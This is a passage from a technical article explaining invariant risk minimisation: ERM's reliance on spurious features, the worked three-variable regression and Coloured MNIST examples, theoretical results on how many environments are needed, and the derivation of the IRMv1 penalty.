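# Invariant risk minimisation and its penalty forms: the conflict with empirical risk and the difficulty of tuning

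## Why the lowest training error can be the wrong target

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictive model on data from several sources, with the aim that the model also works on sources it has never seen. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it to remedy a weakness of ordinary training, which makes a model's average error on the training examples as low as possible. A model trained this way can use any pattern that lowers the error, including patterns that exist only because of how someone collected the data. IRM also requires the model to rely on features for which the same prediction rule is best in every source. This requirement is too hard to optimise exactly for a neural network, so practitioners instead add a penalty to the training loss. Reducing the penalty often increases the training error, and results depend heavily on the penalty's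 weight.

The usual illustration is a thought experiment about labelled photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these photographs reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned the simple rule that a green landscape means cow and a beige one means camel. Lopez-Paz (2026) retells the story in *Against All Likelihood* and hypothesises that the network learns the background rule for the majority of pictures and memorises the few that contradict it, which would explain how the training error can fall to zero.

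The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image tagger recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed cows on a beach. A few photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but they also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. Their classifier, trained on ten locations in the American Southwest, got 19% of animal pictures wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at nine new ones in the same region with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but a gap remained, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation.

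### Environments and two ways to average over them

Suppose the cow photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand in green pastures in the first and 90% in the second. Green predicts "cow" well in both, but the strength of the link differs between countries, while the shape of a cow stays the same. IRM uses that difference as evidence, and it disappears if someone pools the two collections and shuffles them. Shuffling is common practice. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers.

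An environment is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Write $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for the inputs and labels in environment $e$, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss, which measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. The risk of the model in that environment is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

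Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary procedure, minimises the average loss over all training examples, pooled across environments. If the environments supply equal numbers of examples, this minimises the unweighted average of their risks.

A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment (the cow's shape). It is spurious if it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments (the green background). To say what a model loses by leaning on a spurious feature, one needs a target that covers environments outside the training set. Arjovsky and colleagues take the worst case over a large set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of possible environments, most of which nobody has observed:

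$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

OOD stands for "out of distribution". *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) still uses the worst-case goal from this definition, but for a quite different task, editing models that handle both images and text.

The worst-case target is still debatable. Arjovsky (2019) concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between models in all the others. An average over future environments, weighted by how likely each one is, would also make sense if the weights were known. He adds that ERM is essentially the best anyone can do if future environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, only average performance matters, and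 nothing else is known about the problem.

Arjovsky also concedes in the thesis that, with unlimited photographs, ERM would rely on a cow's shape rather than a green background, because the shape matches the label every time and the background only about 90% of the time. He attributes the failure to limited data and to networks with more parameters than examples, which tend to fit whichever pattern is simplest. More data could in principle fix this, so the case against ERM needs an example where more data would not help.

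### A regression that prefers the wrong variable

Arjovsky and colleagues give one with three variables. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the data come from these equations:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

Each $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. The equations can be read as a three-line program that draws $X_1$, computes $Y$ from $X_1$, and then computes $X_2$ from $Y$. Overwriting $X_1$ before the program computes $Y$ therefore changes $Y$, while overwriting $X_2$ at the end has no effect on $Y$ because the program has already computed it.

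One training environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other has $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression can use $X_1$ alone, $X_2$ alone, or both.

Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever the variance, because $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise. Regressing on $X_2$ alone gives the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, which is $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+1)$ and so depends on the environment. Regressing on both combines two noisy measurements of $Y$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. The best combination weights each measurement in inverse proportion to its noise variance, which gives coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$.

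| Regression | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| On X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| On both | 0.091 on X₁, 0.909 on X₂ | 0.048 on X₁, 0.952 on X₂ |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. (A regression on no features, which always predicts zero, is also the same everywhere, so a useful method must require low risk as well as invariance.) The comparison works only because the two variances differ. If both environments had $\sigma^2 = 10$, every row of the table would show matching coefficients and $X_2$ would look as dependable as $X_1$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

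What does ERM do with the pooled data? For weights $a_1$ on $X_1$ and $a_2$ on $X_2$, the prediction error is

$$Y - a_1X_1 - a_2X_2 = (1-a_1-a_2)X_1 + (1-a_2)N_Y - a_2N_2$$

The first term only adds to the squared error, and setting $a_1 = 1 - a_2$ removes it. That leaves a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1-a_2)^2 + a_2^2$ in each environment. The average of 10 and 20 is 15, so with equal amounts of data ERM minimises

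$$15(1-a_2)^2 + a_2^2$$

and the minimum lies at $a_2 = 15/16 = 0.9375$, with $a_1 = 1/16 = 0.0625$. Nearly all the weight goes to the spurious variable. No lack of data is to blame, because the calculation uses exact expectations. By its own standard ERM has also done very well: its average squared error is 0.9375, against 15 for the rule that predicts $Y$ by $X_1$. The invariant rule costs sixteen times as much training error.

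The ERM rule can do badly when something alters $X_2$. Suppose that in a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ a fault holds $X_2$ at zero. The ERM rule then predicts $0.0625X_1$ and its squared error rises to about 18.8, while the invariant rule's stays at 10. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider setting $X_2$ to one million. The ERM rule is then off by roughly 937,500 on every example, while the invariant rule's squared error is still 10. Since their set of possible environments lets $X_2$ take any value, any rule that puts weight on $X_2$ has unbounded risk. The set also allows arbitrary changes to $X_1$, and $Y$ changes one for one with $X_1$, so the weight on $X_1$ must be exactly 1. The invariant rule is therefore the only linear rule with finite worst-case risk, provided the noise in $Y$ stays within a finite range, as they assume.

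This conclusion depends on which environments are in the set. If only $\sigma^2$ could change, the ERM rule would have the lower error whenever $\sigma^2$ was above about 0.88. If $\sigma^2$ ranged from 0 to 20, the worst-case error would be 0.96 for the ERM rule and 20 for the invariant rule. Low noise favours $X_1$ (at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ the errors are 0.88 for ERM and 0.1 for the invariant rule), but the worst-case argument for $X_1$ comes from the possibility that the link between $X_2$ and $Y$ breaks. Arjovsky's thesis makes this plainer with a variant in which the strength of the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ changes. The strength is 10 and 20 in the training environments and could be −200 later, so the correlation can change sign.

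### Training for the worst observed environment

In the three-variable example, minimising the worst risk among the training environments instead of the average makes matters slightly worse, even when the goal is a low worst-case risk. For any choice of weights, the error grows with $\sigma^2$, so the worst training environment is always the one with variance 20. The procedure therefore fits only that environment, and the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.9375 to 0.952.

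Some versions first subtract a baseline from each environment's risk, so that a noisy environment does not dominate. With the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, the environment with variance 10 determines the solution, and the weight on $X_2$ is 0.909. No other baseline lowers that weight much further. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under standard regularity conditions, that the solution of such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with nonnegative weights. Here a weighted average of the two environments behaves like a single environment with a variance between 10 and 20, which keeps the weight on $X_2$ between 0.909 and 0.952. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes the same limit more generally, saying that worst-case training protects against mixtures of the training environments. An environment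 in which $X_2$ is stuck at zero is not a mixture of the two here, so that protection does not extend to it.

### Coloured MNIST

The same conflict appears in an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST. The task is now the standard small test for methods of this kind, and its construction determines how well each type of rule can do.

Each image starts with a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random 25% of these labels are then flipped to give the final labels, which the model has to predict. Each image's colour value starts as a copy of its final label and is then randomly flipped in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Images with a colour value of 1 are red, and the others are green.

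Because the colour copies the label after the 25% noise has been added, it carries information about the label that the digit does not. A rule that reads every digit perfectly but ignores the colour is right 75% of the time in every environment, while a rule that looks only at the colour is right whenever colour and label agree.

| Environment | Colour disagrees with label | Colour-only rule | Digit-only rule |
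| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Second training | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 90% | 10% | 75% |

With training environments of equal size, the colour-only rule averages 85% in training and falls to 10% in the test.

A model with access to both features cannot improve its accuracy on the training distribution by combining them. When digit and colour point to different labels, colour is more likely to be right. In the pooled training data, the colour is right and the digit wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21, while the reverse has probability 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.11. Always following the colour is therefore the most accurate rule, and no rule can exceed its 85% accuracy on fresh images from the training environments. Networks trained by ERM rely mainly on colour, and their accuracy in the test environment is far below chance. By accuracy, worst-case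 training also favours colour, since the colour-only rule scores 80% in its worse training environment and the digit-only rule 75%.

The digit-only rule is not the best rule for the test environment either. A rule that reads the colour and predicts the opposite would score 90% there, but it would score 15% in training, and nothing in the training data would lead anyone to it. The digit-only rule scores 75% however colour relates to the label. No rule can be guaranteed to score higher, because in an environment where colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, only the digit helps predict the label.

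A method must give up ten points of training accuracy to get this guarantee. The only sign in the training data that it should drop colour is that colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one environment and 90% in the other. IRM turns that difference into a constraint by requiring a single classifier to be optimal in both training environments.

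## The exact objective: one classifier optimal in every environment

To state this constraint precisely, Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so the whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. (They use the word "classifier" for regression too.) The model is an invariant predictor if $w$ is the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in every environment at once:

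$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

The classifier $w$ only has to be optimal among classifiers that receive the same features. A classifier that receives only the digit cannot use the colour, so the digit-only rule on Coloured MNIST is an invariant predictor even though the colour-only rule has higher training accuracy.

Many models can be invariant predictors, including useless ones. IRM in its exact form is the search for the one with the lowest total risk over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$:

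$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ in each training environment}$$

The three-variable regression is small enough to solve by hand. Let the representation be a weighted sum $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ and let the classifier multiply it by a number. In an environment with variance $\sigma^2$, the best multiplier is

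$$w^e = \frac{(b_1 + 2b_2)\,\sigma^2}{(b_1^2 + 2b_1b_2 + 2b_2^2)\,\sigma^2 + b_2^2}$$

The best multiplier is the same for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ in only two cases. If $b_2 = 0$, the model uses $X_1$ as its prediction of $Y$ and has an average squared error of 15. If $b_1 = -2b_2$, the best multiplier is zero in both environments, so the model always predicts zero and its average squared error is 30. A representation that keeps $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separate variables fails the constraint because the best pair of coefficients differs between the environments. IRM's solution is therefore the rule that uses $X_1$ alone.

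Larger problems are much harder because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. Checking whether a candidate satisfies the constraint in one environment requires knowing the lowest risk that any classifier on $\Phi$ can reach there, which means training a classifier to its optimum. Two environments therefore require two complete training runs for each candidate $\Phi$, and a small change to $\Phi$ changes both results. This is called a bi-level problem. Linear regression has a formula for the inner solution, but a neural network usually doesn't, which is why penalties such as IRMv1 are used.

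### Equal conditional expectations

For the two most common losses, the constraint is equivalent to a simple statement about the data. Write $m^e(h)$ for the average label among examples in environment $e$ whose representation equals $h$, that is, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$. The squared-error risk then splits into two terms:

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - m^e(\Phi(X^e)))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(m^e(\Phi(X^e)) - w(\Phi(X^e)))^2\right]$$

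The classifier affects only the second term, which is zero when $w(h) = m^e(h)$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to the same answer. With labels coded 0 and 1, the best predicted probability at $h$ is the actual share of examples there with label 1, and that share is again $m^e(h)$. If nothing restricts the form of $w$, one classifier can be optimal in environments $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

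$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both.

On Coloured MNIST, assuming the two labels are equally common, 80% of red images have label 1 in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so colour fails the test. The digit passes because 75% of images of the digits 5 to 9 have label 1 in both environments. Using colour and digit together also fails, because 43% of green images of the digits 5 to 9 have label 1 in the first environment and 25% in the second.

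The condition constrains only how the label depends on the features, so the features may be distributed differently in each environment. Some methods for adapting a model to new data instead force the features to have the same distribution in every environment. In the three-variable regression, that would rule out $X_1$ in its raw form, since its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

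The condition applies only to values of $h$ that occur in both environments, so it can hold trivially. Suppose every photograph from one country carries a watermark and the representation retains it. No value of $h$ then occurs in both environments, and a flexible classifier can apply a separate background rule to each country without violating the condition. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, give the more realistic example of bird photographs in one environment and bird sketches in the other. They expect no benefit from IRM if photographs and sketches end up in different regions of the representation space.

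Arjovsky and colleagues avoid part of this problem by allowing only linear classifiers, so that the fit in one region also determines the predictions elsewhere. But this restriction can exclude good predictors. If $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero, the best coefficient on $X$ is zero in every environment, so the only linear invariant rule predicts zero even though $X$ determines $Y$ completely.

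Lopez-Paz restates the condition for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers as a conditional independence,

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

where $E$ is the index of the environment. Someone who already knows the representation learns nothing more about the label from being told where the example came from. For squared loss the requirement is weaker, because only the mean of the label has to match. In the three-variable regression, the spread of $Y$ around $X_1$ differs between environments, so the independence fails, but the mean is the same and $X_1$ still satisfies IRM's constraint.

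### The link to causes

The idea behind IRM comes from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding the causes of a variable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced the method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They work with structural equation models, which resemble the three-line program for the regression example. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes, or parents, plus noise. Changing one or more of the equations creates a new environment. As long as the equation for $Y$ stays the same, so does the dependence of $Y$ on its parents. In the regression example, $X_1$ is the only parent of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$.

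Peters and colleagues use this fact in reverse to look for parents. For each subset of the measured variables, they test whether one linear regression of $Y$ on that subset fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. Several subsets may pass, so they keep only the variables that appear in every passing subset. If the environments are all identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset passes and the method identifies no causes. They are deliberately this cautious because they want to control the probability of naming a false cause.

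One of their examples uses gene-knockout data. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varies more in the intervention data than in the observational data, so the empty subset fails the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they find no significant difference in YMR321C's activity between the two kinds of data, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes.

This procedure does not carry over well to images. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable and exceeds a million at 20, and a single pixel is unlikely to be the cause of a label. IRM replaces the choice of a subset with a learned representation. It also drops the requirement that the errors have the same distribution across environments. Under that requirement, every subset in the three-variable regression fails the test of Peters and colleagues if there is enough data. Even $X_1$ fails, because the errors in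 predicting from it have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues relate invariance to causation in IRM by allowing environments to alter any equation, provided that no variable ends up causing itself, the mean of $Y$ given its parents does not change, and its variance stays within a finite range. They state, without proof, that a predictor is invariant across all such environments exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and exactly when it predicts the mean of $Y$ from the parents alone.

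Ahuja and colleagues later proved a related result for squared loss. They assume there is a representation $\Phi^*$ such that, given $\Phi^*$, $Y$ has the same mean and the same variance $\xi^2$ in every environment. They also assume that in at least one environment the rest of the input adds no information about $Y$. A model that predicts the mean of $Y$ given $\Phi^*$ has risk $\xi^2$ in every environment. No model can have a lower risk in the environment where the rest of the input adds no information, so no model can have a worst-case risk below $\xi^2$.

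### How many environments are enough

These results concern invariance across every possible environment, but training data come from only a few environments, with finitely many examples from each. Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" for these two reasons. He adds that each example's label gives just a few bits of supervision, and he concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM outperforms ERM.

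Theorists usually set the second problem aside at first by assuming unlimited data from each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues do this for linear models, with the following premises:

- The label is a linear function of some hidden variables plus noise, $Y^e = \gamma \cdot Z_1^e + N^e$. The coefficients $\gamma$ are the same everywhere, and the noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$.
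- The model receives $X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$, a fixed linear mixture with $d$ coordinates. The other hidden variables, $Z_2^e$, may correlate with $Z_1^e$ and with the noise in any way, and differently in each environment.
- Some linear map recovers $Z_1^e$ from $X^e$ exactly.
- The representation $\Phi$ is linear and has rank $r$, which means that it keeps $r$ independent directions out of $d$.
- The training environments lie in "linear general position" of degree $r$. There are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them, and for every nonzero vector $x$ the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e N^e]$, one per environment, span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

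Under these premises, if one classifier on $\Phi$ is optimal in all training environments, the resulting predictor is $\gamma \cdot Z_1$, which is also invariant in every other environment. We can prove this by counting dimensions. Suppose the predictor's coefficients differ from the correct ones by a nonzero vector $x$. For the classifier to be optimal in each training environment, $\Phi$ must map every vector in the last premise to zero. But a linear map of rank $r$ sends only a $(d - r)$-dimensional space to zero, and these vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions, so $x$ must be zero.

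Representations that keep more of the input need fewer environments. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 5 needs more than 7 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 19.

The three-variable regression shows that the premises are sufficient but not necessary. With $d = 2$ and $r = 1$ the theorem requires more than three environments, yet two were enough. Adding environments that differ only in $\sigma^2$ would still not satisfy the last premise. For the rule that always predicts zero, the vectors from all such environments point in the same direction, so that rule stays invariant however many there are. IRM discards it only because its training risk is higher. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the last premise fails only for a set of covariance matrices of measure zero, so matrices drawn at random would satisfy it. But real environments may differ in only one or two respects,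 and then their covariance matrices are not like random draws.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" calls its own theorem "pessimistic". Its simulations use 20 inputs, of which ten are causes of the label and ten are effects. The paper reports that IRMv1, trained on three environments, estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants. In this setting, the theorem would require more than twelve environments for a representation of rank 10. The paper could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models.

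Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the theorem takes the rank of $\Phi$ as given, although nothing in the IRM objective determines it. The theorem also doesn't cover the case of too few environments, which they analyse in a classification model with label $y = \pm 1$. Given the label, $d_c$ invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, the same in every environment. The other $d_e$ features are spurious, and are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which depend on the environment. The input is an invertible linear mixture of all these features.

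The threshold is the number of spurious dimensions, $d_e$. With more than $d_e$ training environments, and apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier uses no spurious features. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, and linearly independent means $\mu_e$, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has strictly lower risk than the best predictor built on the invariant features alone, so the exact solution to IRM is not the invariant predictor.

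For example, suppose there are two spurious features, each with variance 1. For positive examples, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. For negative examples, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum meets IRM's criterion for invariance because in both environments it has variance 2 and a mean of 3 for positive examples and −3 for negative ones.

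A truly invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 gives 84% accuracy by itself. If we add one to this example, IRM's best solution combines it with the sum of the two spurious features and is right 99% of the time in training. In an environment where the means of the spurious features change sign, it is right about 7% of the time. By symmetry, logistic regression on the pooled data would learn the same rule here, so IRM gains nothing over ERM. A third environment with spurious means 3 and 1 would expose the problem, because no weighted sum of the two spurious features has the same relation to the label in all three.

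In general, we look for a weighted sum of the spurious features whose mean is the same multiple of its variance in every environment, since that ratio determines the best classifier. Each environment adds one equation in the $d_e$ weights, and a solution exists when there are at most $d_e$ environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a model using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and, in any environment where the combined spurious signal is strong enough, make fewer errors than the best invariant model.

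They checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their correlation with the label held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched ERM and failed when the correlation reversed, although with exactly six it occasionally found the invariant solution. With more than six, its accuracy came close to that of the best invariant predictor. For these dimensions ($d = 9$, $r = 3$), the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues would require more than nine environments.

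The gap between the two counts grows when the input has many more coordinates than underlying features. With 1,000 coordinates and a representation of rank 10, the older count exceeds a thousand environments, while the newer one depends only on $d_e$. The newer count may still be more than are available, since images can contain many spurious features and datasets often have only a few environments. It also suggests why IRM can work with two environments in the standard small examples, since the three-variable regression and Coloured MNIST each have a single spurious feature. Both counts are for linear models, and Rosenfeld and colleagues have a separate, more negative result for nonlinear ones.

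### How much data each method needs

Ahuja and colleagues study the other half of the problem, finite data. They compare ERM with a version of IRM that minimises training risk among models whose average IRMv1 penalty, a squared gradient, is at most a small number $\epsilon$. Their analysis assumes a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, with bounds $L$ on the loss and $L'$ on its gradient, and allows a failure probability $\delta$.

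The first case is covariate shift, in which the inputs are distributed differently in each environment but the mean of the label given the whole input never changes. The full input is then already an invariant representation, and both methods converge to the same solution. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk, these numbers of examples suffice:

$$\text{ERM:} \quad \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{IRM:} \quad \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

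The second term for IRM does not depend on the number of candidate models, so the first term dominates when $\mathcal{H}$ is large. That first term exceeds the ERM figure by only the constant $(8L^2/\nu^2)\log 2$. These results do not clearly favour either method, but they are upper bounds, and the true requirements could differ more.

The second case covers inputs that include effects of the label, or variables that share a hidden cause with it (a confounder). Here ERM converges to the wrong model even with unlimited data. For linear models in sufficiently varied environments, IRM's coefficients come within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the correct ones once the number of examples exceeds

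$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

Halving $\epsilon$ thus quadruples the amount of data required. The result also holds when labels are polynomial functions of the causes, but for degree $p$ and $n$ inputs the number of environments must grow like $n^p$. Ahuja and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof for the linear case, and the main conclusions did not change.

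They tested the comparison on four versions of Coloured MNIST, with two training environments and a test environment in which the colour relation reverses:

- In the covariate-shift version, the labels have no noise and the colours start out random. An image whose colour matches its label enters the dataset with probability 90% or 80% in training and 10% in the test, and the other images enter with the complementary probabilities.
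- In the original version, colour is an effect of the label.
- In the confounded version, colour is a noisy copy of the random variable that decides whether to flip the label.
- In the hybrid version, colour follows the label with probability 80% and the flip variable otherwise.

They trained the same small network with ERM and with IRMv1 on 1,000 to 60,000 examples, ten times for each size. The average test errors, in per cent, were:

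| Version | 1,000 examples (ERM / IRM) | 10,000 examples (ERM / IRM) | 60,000 examples (ERM / IRM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | 47.3 / 42.8 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |
| Original | 78.0 / 77.1 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 72.0 / 32.8 |
| Confounded | 65.2 / 65.6 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 67.6 / 44.9 |
| Hybrid | 65.4 / 67.0 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, ERM stops relying on colour when it has enough data, much as Arjovsky predicts in his thesis for the cow photographs. In the other three versions, ERM hardly improves with more data, while IRM improves a lot, but only from about 10,000 examples. A classifier that read every digit correctly would have an error of 25% in those three versions. IRM's error is within eight points of that on two of them, but on the confounded version it is 45%, only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that confounding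 needs more data to overcome.

Their regression experiments used ten inputs and two training environments. Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM again performed similarly. Under confounding, the squared error of the estimated coefficients with 50 examples was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM, but with 2,000 examples it was 0.07 for both. ERM's bias is very small in this setup, so IRM's advantage disappears with more data, the opposite of what happened with the images. The linear theory requires far more than two environments for ten inputs, so the experiments do not directly test its guarantee.

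Whether IRM is likely to help on a real dataset therefore depends on how the labels were produced. Ahuja and colleagues point out that in many image datasets, people chose the labels by looking at the pictures. If annotators in every environment would give the same picture the same label, the setting is close to covariate shift, and ERM should do well given enough data. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. Because that label does not come from the image, its relation to what the image shows can change between environments, and they expect a search for invariance to be more useful there.

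## From constraint to penalty: IRMv1 and related penalties

To avoid training separate classifiers just to check the exact constraint, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that they can estimate in one pass over the data. The result is IRMv1, the standard relaxation of IRM:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, g^e(\Phi)^2 \big), \qquad \text{where} \quad g^e(\Phi) = \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)$$

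Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, and its output is the prediction. The classifier is reduced to a number $w$, fixed at 1, that multiplies this output. The gradient $g^e$ is the rate at which the risk in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1. For a convex loss, a gradient of zero means no rescaling of the output would lower the risk in that environment. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much a nonzero gradient counts relative to the training loss.

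A chain of simplifications connects rescaling to finding invariant features. The chain is easiest to follow for squared loss and linear classifiers.

### A smooth measure of suboptimality

The first step moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \right]$$

The function $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier on $\Phi$ in environment $e$. It must change smoothly with $\Phi$ and $w$ for gradient descent to work.

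With squared loss, the best linear classifier in environment $e$ is $w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, where $\Phi$ is the vector of features in that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use the three-variable regression to show why the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$, an obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$, fails. Let the representation be the two features $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that the model predicts $Y$ by $X_1$ whatever $c$ is. At $c = 0$ the representation omits $X_2$, and this $w$ is optimal in every environment. A good penalty would therefore lead the optimiser towards $c = 0$.

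The best classifier on these features has the coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(c(\sigma^2+1))$. The second one grows without limit as $c$ shrinks, because the classifier makes up for a smaller feature with a larger multiplier. For $c \neq 0$, the squared distance works out as

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

At $c = 0$ the penalty suddenly drops to zero. The closer the representation comes to the right answer, the larger the penalty gets, so gradient descent pushes the representation away from that answer. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even heavy regularisation of the regression did not fix this. They also say the distance approaches zero as $c$ grows, but by the formula above that is only roughly true, and only when $\sigma^2$ is small; for $\sigma^2 = 10$ the limit is 0.83.

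The trouble comes from inverting a matrix that is nearly singular. Multiplying the difference $w - w^e_\Phi$ by $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ undoes the inversion:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] \right\|^2$$

This is the squared residual of the normal equations, the linear equations that any least-squares solution satisfies. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2\sigma^4$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c = 0$. For $\sigma^2 = 10$ the two measures compare as follows:

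| $c$ | Squared distance between classifiers | Squared residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Fixing the classifier at 1

A network can shrink the residual without changing its predictions by multiplying all its features by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by $\gamma$. This multiplies the residual by $\gamma$ and the penalty by $\gamma^2$, so $\gamma = 0.1$ cuts any model's penalty by 99%. An optimiser that can adjust both $\Phi$ and $w$ could therefore make the penalty negligible while keeping the spurious features.

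Fixing $w$ closes the loophole. It costs nothing in what the model can express, because for any invertible map $\Psi$

$$w \circ \Phi = (w \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ \Phi)$$

and so a nonzero linear classifier can take any other nonzero value if the representation absorbs the change. Training then searches over $\Phi$ alone.

By this argument $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$ would be as good a choice as any. But then only the first feature would affect the prediction, and the model might as well have a single feature and $w = 1$. Arjovsky and colleagues admit that this looks paradoxical, and they prove that it is enough when everything is linear. Write the whole model as $v \cdot X$ and its risk as $R^e(v)$, and assume that the risk is convex and differentiable. Then some linear representation and some classifier that is optimal on it in every environment together produce $v$ if and only if

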